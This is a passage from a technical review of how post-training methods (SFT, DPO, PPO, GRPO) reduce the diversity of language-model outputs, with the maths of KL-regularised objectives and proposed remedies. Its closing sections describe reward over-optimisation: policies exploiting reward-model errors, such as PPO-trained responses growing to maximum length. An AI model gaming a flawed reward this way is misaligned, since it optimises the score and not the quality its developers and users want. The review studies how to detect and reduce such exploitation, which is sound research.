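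A stage's effect on variety depends on how much the earlier stages left. DPO removed little from Think, which had little variety left, and much more from Instruct. The −38 for Instruct is measured from the base model, but its SFT stage started from the Think model, which was at −62. Training on broader data therefore restored some of the lost variety, a median of 40% across tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data matters as well as the method. They did not vary the data while holding everything else fixed, so this is an association.

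The loss on a single task can also be much larger than the average. In Instruct, reinforcement learning removed only 5% of the base model's variety on average, but 37% on GSM8K. Verifiable rewards can therefore sharply narrow a model's answers, here towards one standard way of solving the problem.

The responses lost far more variety in meaning than in wording. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 different responses out of 16 to about 1.8. On creative writing, Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so counting only n-grams would have shown an increase in diversity. Readers may still prefer the less varied models, since the judge chose the stories of both Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

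Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, and report that this recovered no diversity. This holds for most tasks but not for summarisation, where variety of meaning in summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Some of the added variety may have come from errors, because suppressing the reasoning also made summaries much worse. The claim that the loss of diversity lies entirely in the model's weights, whatever the format of the answer, is too strong for this task.

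### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

Wrong answers add unwanted variety. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers and eight correct ones, and training makes all 16 correct, diversity falls even if the model can still use as many correct methods as before.

Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects on six tasks with answers that a program can check. They calculate variety of meaning once over all responses, $D_a$, and once over the correct responses only, $D_c$. The share of the loss that reflects narrowing among correct answers is

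$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

If training lowers $D_a$ from 0.40 to 0.20 and $D_c$ from 0.25 to 0.15, half of the loss remains after discarding the errors.

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

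Much of the apparent loss of variety on code thus comes from removing faulty programs, while on exact instructions the model does give fewer kinds of acceptable answer. The low figure for HumanEval depends partly on the measure, because SBERT's vectors come from a network built for ordinary language. In a comparison of program structure, the trained models' correct solutions were still more alike than the base model's.

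Repeated sampling helps less when a model's correct answers are less varied. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but much of this gap arises because Think was already right 93% of the time. Two models with about 49% accuracy on algebra problems allow a fairer comparison. Think without its written reasoning had half as much variety among its correct answers as an RL-Zero model, and voting raised its accuracy by 7 points, compared with 15 for the RL-Zero model.

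The order of stages also matters. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on reasoning tasks raised single-attempt accuracy but quickly lowered pass@$k$, and that later reinforcement learning didn't restore it. But Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues that found preference-tuned models keep more diversity than others when one counts only high-quality outputs.

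### Viewpoints a model stops expressing

Questions without a correct answer can't be divided this way. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell which viewpoints had disappeared, because their measures compare texts without identifying the positions taken in them.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured positions directly with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each of six value dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and tested each copy on questions left out of its training.

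Training a model to favour one side of a question can reduce variety in two ways. In default collapse, the model nearly always takes that side when the prompt doesn't specify one. In loss of steerability, it no longer takes the other side even when told to. The developer may have intended default collapse, but loss of steerability leaves the model unable to serve a user who wants the other side.

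Averaged over the 12 copies of Llama 3.1, SFT raised the share of questions answered with the trained side from 50% to 100%, and lowered the share on which the model could follow instructions in both directions from 88% to 0.9%. The model also became much worse at recognising which answer matched a described view, so most failures didn't look like refusals.

In the RLHF experiments, Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons and varied how often the labels favoured one side. The table shows how often Llama took the trained side by default. They write $\beta$ for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the table converts their values to KL coefficients.

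| Labels favouring the trained side | Strong penalty ($\beta = 0.2$) | Weak penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

With a weak penalty, a three-to-one majority in the labels had the same effect as unanimity. The reward model scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, and the training objective then heavily favoured that answer. A lead of 0.1 points, typical of these reward models, multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.6 when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.2 and by 148 when it is 0.02. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al.) traces this concentration to the objective itself.

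The loss of steerability was milder when the models answered in their own words. A judge rated how far each answer followed the requested view on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. For Llama, SFT lowered the average score for requests against the trained side from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still argued for the requested view. After RLHF, the average over both directions was between 4.3 and 5.5. Longer training lowered it, but a weaker penalty did not.

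Further training on questions solely about which answer matched which view brought steerability after SFT back to 95%, while the model still took the trained side on 90% of neutral questions.

This study uses a learned reward, unlike the Olmo comparison, but it doesn't test ordinary PPO either. Because the models had only two permitted answers, Dierking and colleagues could calculate the RLHF objective exactly, without sampling responses or training a critic. They ran each setting once. After RLHF, many models assigned less than half of their probability to the two answer letters, so some multiple-choice results compare two unlikely outputs. The training was deliberately one-sided to show what a narrow reward can do, but a commercial model trained on many values at once may lose less variety.

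### What belongs to the PPO stage

In a direct comparison on short summaries, PPO with a learned reward reduced variety below the SFT model's level, and by a large amount across repeated answers to one prompt. We can't work out from this evidence what percentage of the total loss from base model to finished assistant is due to PPO, because Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the base model and the Olmo checkpoints weren't trained with PPO. Variety fell 62% during Think's SFT, so it is unsafe to blame PPO for a finished model's narrowness. But that figure depends on data from two teachers and may not apply to an InstructGPT-style model that learned from about 40 people.

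A clean test would start every run from the same SFT checkpoint, use the same prompts, and measure the base model's diversity too. One group of runs would use PPO with a learned reward model. A second would continue SFT for the same number of updates, to show how much diversity is lost through further training of any kind. A third would use PPO with a program that checks answers in place of the reward model, on tasks where both kinds of reward are possible. Comparing PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling at the same KL divergence would help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of PPO's updates.

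The comparison would also have to hold quality fixed. Raising the sampling temperature spreads probability more evenly over tokens, which makes any model's output more varied but usually worse. Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Measuring each model at several temperatures would show whether PPO gives less variety than SFT at the same quality, or only a different balance between variety and quality. Each condition would need several seeds and answers of similar length.

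## Why the training objective favours few answers, and objectives that do not

Even a perfectly trained policy can give almost the same answer every time, because the penalised objective often has a narrow optimum. That optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the normalising sum and leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

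The first term on the right measures how much more likely one response is than the other under the reference model. The second is the difference in their rewards, multiplied by $1/\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to work out when training can preserve several good answers.

### How reward and reference divide the probability

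If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy grows exponentially with the reward gap. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 points gives a log ratio of 100, making the higher-scoring response about $2.7\times10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A learned reward model can easily be wrong by 0.1 points, so noise may determine which response is favoured.

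When two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model. This is usually the case for correct solutions with verifiable rewards, since each scores 1. The optimal policy produces wrong answers less often than the reference model does, but if the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of $\beta$.

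When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which one training favours. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, answer A has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05. Answer B has a higher reward, 1.0, but a lower reference log-probability, −5.95.

| $\beta$ | Probability of B relative to A at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 times |
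| 0.15 | 0.79 times |
| 0.132 | equal |
| 0.1 | 1.8 times |
| 0.01 | about 10 billion times |

The preferred answer changes near $\beta = 0.13$. The two answers' probabilities stay within a factor of three only while $\beta$ is between about 0.08 and 0.31. A pair with a different reward gap would need a different range, so no single $\beta$ can balance the good answers to every prompt.

### A small majority becomes near-certainty

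The same arithmetic applies when people disagree. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and that the reward model has learned this exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is then $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ higher than B's. If the reference model is evenly split and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58, and gives A 98% of the time.

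| People who prefer A | A's share at $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 0.1$ | At $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, with two answers, the probability of each at the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent $1/\beta$ is between 10 and 100.

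They expect this to affect wording as well as opinions, because the optimal policy would nearly always use the same synonym even when people only slightly prefer it. However, this depends on $\beta$. A 51% preference becomes 98% at $\beta = 0.01$ but only 60% at $\beta = 0.1$, which leaves plenty of variety.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. Other researchers had blamed such bias on overfitted reward models, or on using one reward function for people who disagree. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

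Setting $\beta$ to 1 removes the exponent but leaves the reference model's bias. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time and 60% of people prefer B, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ still gives A 86% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also argue that early stopping can't fully solve the problem, because training still moves the policy towards a biased target.

### Is reverse KL "mode-seeking"?

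A common explanation for why training favours few answers is the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty is reverse KL, which textbooks describe as mode-seeking, meaning that a model that can't fit a distribution with several peaks settles on one of them. Forward KL instead makes the model spread probability over all the peaks. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang et al.) gave this as a reason for trying other penalties.

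The textbook picture of how the two directions of KL divergence differ comes from fitting a simple curve, such as a single bell curve, to data with two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the direction matters there because no bell curve can match both peaks. A distribution flexible enough to match them does so under either direction. A language model is very flexible, so on this argument a policy trained to the optimum would reproduce the target's shape, whether it has one peak or several.

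The penalty's direction does change the target, though. With forward KL, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This formula applies when the reference model can already produce a response with the highest reward. Equal rewards again leave the reference ratio unchanged. In the example with a 60% majority and an even reference, the two penalties compare as follows.

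| $\beta$ | A's share with reverse KL | A's share with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9999% | 98% |

Forward KL still exaggerates the majority, but as $\beta$ falls, the minority answer's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$, not exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues say that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities. Forward KL indeed does not guarantee coverage, but in this example the difference between the two directions of KL is large at equal $\beta$. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues conclude that switching to another f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL, does not eliminate the bias.

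Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with variants of DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL raised the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.151 to 0.210 but lowered alignment accuracy from 67.2% to 54.3%. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, gave 66.8% accuracy but only slightly more variety than reverse KL, at 0.159.

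GRPO gives another reason to doubt that the direction of the KL penalty alone does much to preserve variety. GRPO runs lose variety even though, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, the usual GRPO penalty may in effect estimate forward KL rather than the reverse KL its designers intended.

### Possible in theory, absent in practice

In an appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems at first to contradict all this. They train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them, and they wanted to be sure that the first would not settle on a single kind of error. If the reference model gives every response some probability, then so does the optimal policy, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ is never zero.

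The proof is correct, but it uses a very weak definition of collapse. For the 60% majority at $\beta = 0.1$, the minority answer appears about once in 59 samples. At $\beta = 0.02$ it appears about once in 640 million, so in practice no user would see it and PPO would not sample it during training. An ordinary language model gives every token some probability even without a penalty, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

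GX-Chen and colleagues use a more practical definition, under which a distribution covers the good answers only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability. Under this definition, whether a KL penalty prevents collapse depends on the combination of rewards, reference probabilities and $\beta$.

### Does maximising expected return cause the collapse?

Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the narrowing begins before that point. They attribute the collapse to the first term of the objective, the average reward, and regard the KL penalty as only opposing it.

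They study the simplest possible policy, which chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and has one adjustable logit for each. Write $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $i$ and $A_i$ for its advantage, the reward minus the current average. When training follows the exact gradient of the average reward,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

The update to each outcome is its advantage multiplied by its probability. A common outcome with a positive advantage therefore gets larger updates, which can make it more common still, even relative to equally good answers. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and a wrong one 50%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, but the update to the first is 0.15 and the update to the second is 0.10. If training continues until the wrong answer falls to 1%, the correct answers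 end up at about 82% and 17%. The ratio between them has grown from 1.5 to almost 5, although both earn the same reward.

The log-ratio formula shows that, for any positive $\beta$, the optimum of the penalised objective keeps equally rewarded answers in the reference model's ratio, here 3 to 2. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable and that regularisation can only delay it is therefore too strong for this objective. The KL penalty pushes the policy towards the reference ratio, but whether the policy stays there during a real run depends on how strong the penalty is.

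An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training often doesn't reach the optimum. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, and gave both numbers the same reward. The optimal policy would have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, but across a range of $\beta$ values and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model output more often, but some settled on 2. The optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2, but a feedback loop that amplifies early chance differences can.

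Sinha and colleagues show a related effect in a small grid world with two equally rewarded end points. The policy could reach one by 35 paths and the other by 7. During GRPO training, it reached both early on but soon went only to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. Similarly, an answer that a language model can phrase in many ways may have an advantage over an equally good answer with few phrasings.

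The theory treats each outcome's logit as independent, but a language model's parameters affect all its responses at once, and PPO's clipping changes the size of the updates. The formula therefore can't predict how fast a PPO run will lose diversity. Its central feature still applies to PPO, which also learns from each response in proportion to how often the policy writes it.

### When concentrating on the best answer is right

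One could reply that optimisation is supposed to find the best answer and stick to it. A chess program that played the second-best move 40% of the time because 40% of experts liked it would be a worse program. On this view, anyone who wants variety should include it in the objective instead of hoping that training will preserve it.

The reply holds when the user sees one answer and the reward is reliable. Suppose synthetic geometry solves 60% of the problems in a set, coordinate geometry solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which kind of problem it faces. The table compares a policy that always uses synthetic geometry with one that picks a method at random, choosing synthetic geometry 60% of the time and coordinate geometry 40% of the time.

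| Attempts per problem | Always synthetic | 60:40 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% |
| 8 | 60% | 99% |

Always choosing the more successful method is better when there is only one attempt, but the mixture is far better when there are several attempts and some way to recognise a correct solution. The one-attempt result also applies to matters of taste. If 60% of users want a short answer and each gets a single reply, always answering briefly satisfies 60% of them, while answering briefly at random 60% of the time satisfies 52%.

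Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern on mathematics problems. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but on the hardest grade-school problems, their more varied model beat it by 10% when both had 128 attempts at each problem. The more varied model needed only 84 attempts to match standard DPO's result with 128.

Concentration can also correct for noisy labels. If 80% of labellers choose the right answer to a factual question and the rest make a mistake, a policy that matched the labels would be wrong 20% of the time. The optimal policy exaggerates majorities, which Slocum and colleagues liken to taking a majority vote. They suspect that losing this correction is one reason quality fell when they made their models very diverse, since raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used and much of that disagreement is probably random.

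The reply fails when the user needs to know the proportions. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain would decide differently if 90% wanted the vegan dish than if 20% did, but a model that always gives the majority preference doesn't show how large the majority is. Concentrating on a few answers is also a fault in brainstorming, fiction and generating training data, where each new sample should add something different.

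Favouring one answer is least defensible when the difference in reward between answers is smaller than the reward model's error. The policy then produces one answer almost every time, even though it may be no better than the others. If the reward model overrates that answer, the same shift towards it both reduces variety and over-optimises the reward.

### Larger β and other remedies

Two of the new objectives here have been tested using PPO with a learned reward model: preference matching, by Xiao and colleagues, and a curiosity bonus that Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The remaining evidence comes mostly from algorithms other than PPO.

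| Remedy | Training method in the main tests | What supplied the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Larger $\beta$ | PPO | learned reward model |
| Preference matching | PPO | learned reward model |
| Curiosity bonus | PPO | learned reward model |
| Other divergences | variants of DPO, and some PPO | preference data; a sentiment classifier for PPO |
| Reward re-anchoring (MARA) | a variant of RLOO in the chat test | learned reward model in the chat test, rules elsewhere |
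| Separate entropy control (Soft Preference Learning) | variant of DPO | preference data |
| Entropy under a quality constraint (QEMPO) | variant of DPO, and online training with GRPO's advantages | preference data; checked answers online |
| Inverse probability scaling | GRPO | rules and scoring programs |

In theory, raising $\beta$ preserves diversity, but it also leaves more probability on poor answers and can't change the ratio between equally rewarded ones. In Kirk and colleagues' PPO experiments, raising $\beta$ reduced diversity instead.

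When Wang and colleagues added a penalty based on forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence to PPO's reward, the penalty varied so widely that the critic could not learn to predict it, and training became unstable. Moving the penalty to the loss gave a better balance of reward and divergence. Those runs treated a film-review classifier's score as the true reward, so they don't show how such penalties behave with a flawed reward model.

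### Re-anchoring the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues designed mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA) to make every good answer equally likely at the optimum. The developer picks a threshold $\tau$ above which a response counts as good. In each batch, the software finds the good response $z$ that is most probable under the reference model, then replaces the reward of every good response $y$ with

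$$r(z) + \beta\bigl(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives two good answers probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the rarer one receives a bonus of $0.1\times\log 4 = 0.139$ points, which cancels its fourfold disadvantage. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers at nearly equal rates while still following the required format. In the test closest to ordinary RLHF, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a learned reward model. They used a second reward model to score the answers to new prompts, and counted how many answers to each prompt differed in substance.

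| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct answers | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward-KL version improved the count of distinct answers and the second model's score without losing much training reward. But neither version restored variety of meaning to its original level. The reverse-KL version's gain in distinct answers could be chance, since the standard errors for that count are about 0.25.

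MARA also erases the reward differences among responses above the threshold. This is harmless when those responses are all correct, but it needs more care with a learned reward, which can wrongly score a bad response above the threshold. Such a response gets the full bonus, which is largest for the responses that are least probable under the reference model, including long or oddly worded ones.

### Controlling entropy separately

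The KL penalty does two jobs at once. Expanding it gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr]$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards text that the reference model finds probable. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning gives each part its own coefficient, here $\eta$ for entropy and $\kappa$ for the reference (they write $\alpha$ and $\beta$). The optimum becomes

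$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\kappa/\eta}\;e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

Setting both to $\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. For the 60% majority with an even reference and $\kappa = 0.1$, raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers A's share from 98% to 88%. At $\eta = 1$, A's share is 60%, the same as among people.

With $\kappa$ fixed, raising $\eta$ works like raising the sampling temperature for whole responses. Raising the ordinary temperature affects each token separately, so a long answer accumulates unlikely tokens and soon becomes gibberish. Raising $\eta$ flattens the distribution over whole responses and preserves their ranking by probability. In Slocum and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than ordinary temperature on all nine pairs of measures. On six of the nine pairs, it beat every sampling method they tried.

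*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* repeated the comparison on other models and found the method unreliable. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised average diversity from 36.95 under the standard objective to 40.75, with almost no loss of quality. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered diversity from 38.03 to 37.19 and the quality score from 7.80 to 6.71.

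The paper's own method, QEMPO, maximises entropy while requiring an average reward at least as high as that of the RLHF optimum. Its simplest form has no reference model, and its optimum is proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$ for some $\eta$. In offline tests, it gave more diversity than the standard objective on all four models, with at least equal quality. In online training, entropy at first rose so much that reward fell sharply, because the policy could also reduce its loss by making wrong answers more varied. Applying the entropy term only to correct answers stabilised training, but this requires knowing which answers are correct, which a learned reward can only estimate.

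Xiao and colleagues' preference matching has the same form with $\eta = 1$, so the policy's probabilities equal the preferences that the reward model has learned. They find that, for a regulariser that is a function of a response's probability to produce this match, it must essentially be $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, whose average is the entropy. Nonsense strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, so an entropy bonus over all strings can draw a policy towards nonsense. For real training, they therefore use a version restricted to responses that resemble natural language.

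With PPO, this version reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller OPT model. Both policies were still some way from an exact match. The divergence is also calculated as if the reward model's preferences were correct. Any error in them becomes part of the target, and the unrestricted form has no reference model to counteract it.

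### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's share of the current group of samples, to cancel the probability that multiplies its update. If 12 of 16 responses reach one correct answer and 4 reach another, and each answer has a reward of 1, the rewards become $1/0.75 = 1.33$ and $1/0.25 = 4$. The rarer answer becomes more likely until the two are equally common. In general, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

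They tested the method on problems with a known list of valid solutions, such as finding every causal graph consistent with some data. Each score is the percentage of valid solutions that the trained models produced, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

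These are the largest gains from any of the remedies, but the method is difficult to transfer to RLHF. Sinha and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to PPO, whose updates depend on a critic's predictions rather than counts of outcomes. Open-ended answers are also rarely identical, so every response in a group would have the same share and the scaling would do nothing unless the responses were first clustered by meaning.

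Making probabilities proportional to reward also requires rewards with a meaningful zero, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model determines only the differences between rewards. Even with suitable rewards, this target can give bad answers too much probability in total. If one good answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred poor ones have a reward of 0.1 each, the good answer gets only 9% of the probability.

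### Rewarding curiosity in PPO

Sun and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add a reward for novelty at each token. A small network predicts the reference model's internal representation of the text after the next token. Its prediction error is the novelty reward, so a kind of text that the policy has produced many times receives a smaller reward than an unfamiliar one. The novelty reward is zero whenever the policy picks its most probable token.

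They trained four models with ordinary PPO and with the bonus, and drew ten summaries of each Reddit post. Ordinary PPO gave less varied summaries than SFT, and the next table shows how much of that lost variety the bonus recovered, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Wording recovered | Meaning recovered | Reward without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 37% | 18% | 0.90, 0.95 |
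| Gemma 7B | 8% | 6% | 2.02, 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 8% | 1.14, 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 11% | 3.33, 3.49 |

The bonus restored more variety in wording than in meaning on every model, probably because it rewards unexpected tokens and a synonym can be as unexpected as a new idea. The reward did not fall on any model, but PPO was optimising that same reward, so this doesn't rule out over-optimisation. Sun and colleagues also report higher scores from a GPT-4 judge on the chat questions of MT-Bench, which is better evidence that the added variety did not lower quality.

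## Making the reward model harder to exploit

Bonuses for entropy or curiosity can keep a policy's answers varied, but they don't correct the reward model's errors. Other methods address these errors by lowering the reward where reward models disagree or a response looks unfamiliar, training the reward model to ignore irrelevant features, capping the reward for high scores, or discounting scores that a small error could overturn. These methods need no new human labels, unlike retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses.

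### Disagreement between reward models

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons will often make different mistakes about an unfamiliar response. An ensemble uses this disagreement as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues studied two cautious ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = \bar R - \nu\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\bigl(R_i-\bar R\bigr)^2$$

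The second rule, uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO), takes the mean score and subtracts the variance multiplied by a coefficient $\nu$. In the invented example below, four reward models score three answers, and $\nu$ is 1.

| Answer | True quality | Four scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Overrated by one model | 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
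| Overrated by all four | 0.0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

The plain mean ties the first two answers, while both cautious rules rank the sound one higher. But every rule ranks the worst answer first, because all four models overrate it.

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation in PPO runs, as measured by a gold reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), also found that ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, since the policy can still exploit features that every model in the ensemble scores too highly.

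Each ensemble member's score can be written as the true quality, plus an error $c(y)$ that all members share, plus an error $e_i(y)$ of its own. Averaging shrinks the individual errors but not $c(y)$, and the variance across members measures only the individual errors. The shared error can be large because the members usually start from the same pretrained network, so they represent a response by almost the same internal features. They also learn from the same comparisons, so if longer answers happened to win in those, all the members can learn to reward length. Changing the random seed changes the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the data, which may not be enough to produce different mistakes.

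Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested both rules by using PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca-7B. Their reward models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Each ensemble had four members that differed only in random seed. Over-optimisation still occurred with the ensembles. With UWO, responses grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under plain PPO. This would be expected if all four members overrated length. The minimum rule gave shorter responses.

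Wang and colleagues combined five small reward models, each built on a different pretrained network, which should make their errors less alike. With UWO, the gold reward peaked 1.00 point above its starting value, compared with 1.20 for PPO with a single reward model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of using different pretrained networks, because the single model was larger and had already been trained on other preference data.

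### Reward models trained to be pessimistic

Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) starts with a single ordinary reward model and makes it pessimistic by repeatedly training it against the responses it rates highest.

1. The supervised model writes 64 responses to each prompt in a batch, and the software selects the one with the highest score, $y_{\text{top}}$.
2. The supervised model writes another response, $y_{\text{base}}$, at a lower sampling temperature.
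3. A gradient step changes the reward model to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y_{\text{top}}) - r_\phi(x,y_{\text{base}})\bigr] + \omega\,\mathcal{L}(\phi)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the human comparisons and $\omega$ is a weight, set to 10. The first term lowers the score of whichever response currently scores highest. If that response deserves its score, lowering it will contradict some of the comparisons and raise the second term. If no comparison supports the score, the reward model can lower it with little increase in the second term.

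Searching for the reward model's errors by picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses requires no training. Training a second network to find them would be unstable, because both networks would keep changing.

On Reddit posts, PET raised the win rate of best-of-64 sampling against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. But PPO with the pessimistic reward and no KL penalty did barely better than PPO with the ordinary reward and a penalty, so for PPO on summaries, PET did little more than replace the penalty.

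The gain was larger in a second task, where the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. PET with PPO scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The same classifier produced the training labels and scored the tone, so the true reward was known exactly.

Their theoretical guarantee applies to best-of-$n$ policies, provided that the comparisons cover them and the reward model can represent the true reward. Best-of-64 sampling moves at most 3.2 nats from the supervised model, whereas the PPO policy trained on the pessimistic reward moved 114. It is encouraging that the reward model remained useful that far away, but the theorem doesn't explain why it did.

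### Keeping to tokens the reward model has seen

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), by Dai and colleagues, penalises unfamiliar tokens without changing the reward model's scores. Alongside its scoring layer, their reward model keeps a next-token prediction layer, which learns to predict the text in the comparison data. BSPO calls a token written by the policy unsupported if this prediction layer gives it a probability below 0.0001. It then trains the critic to predict a return of −15, lower than any real return, for the text ending in that token.

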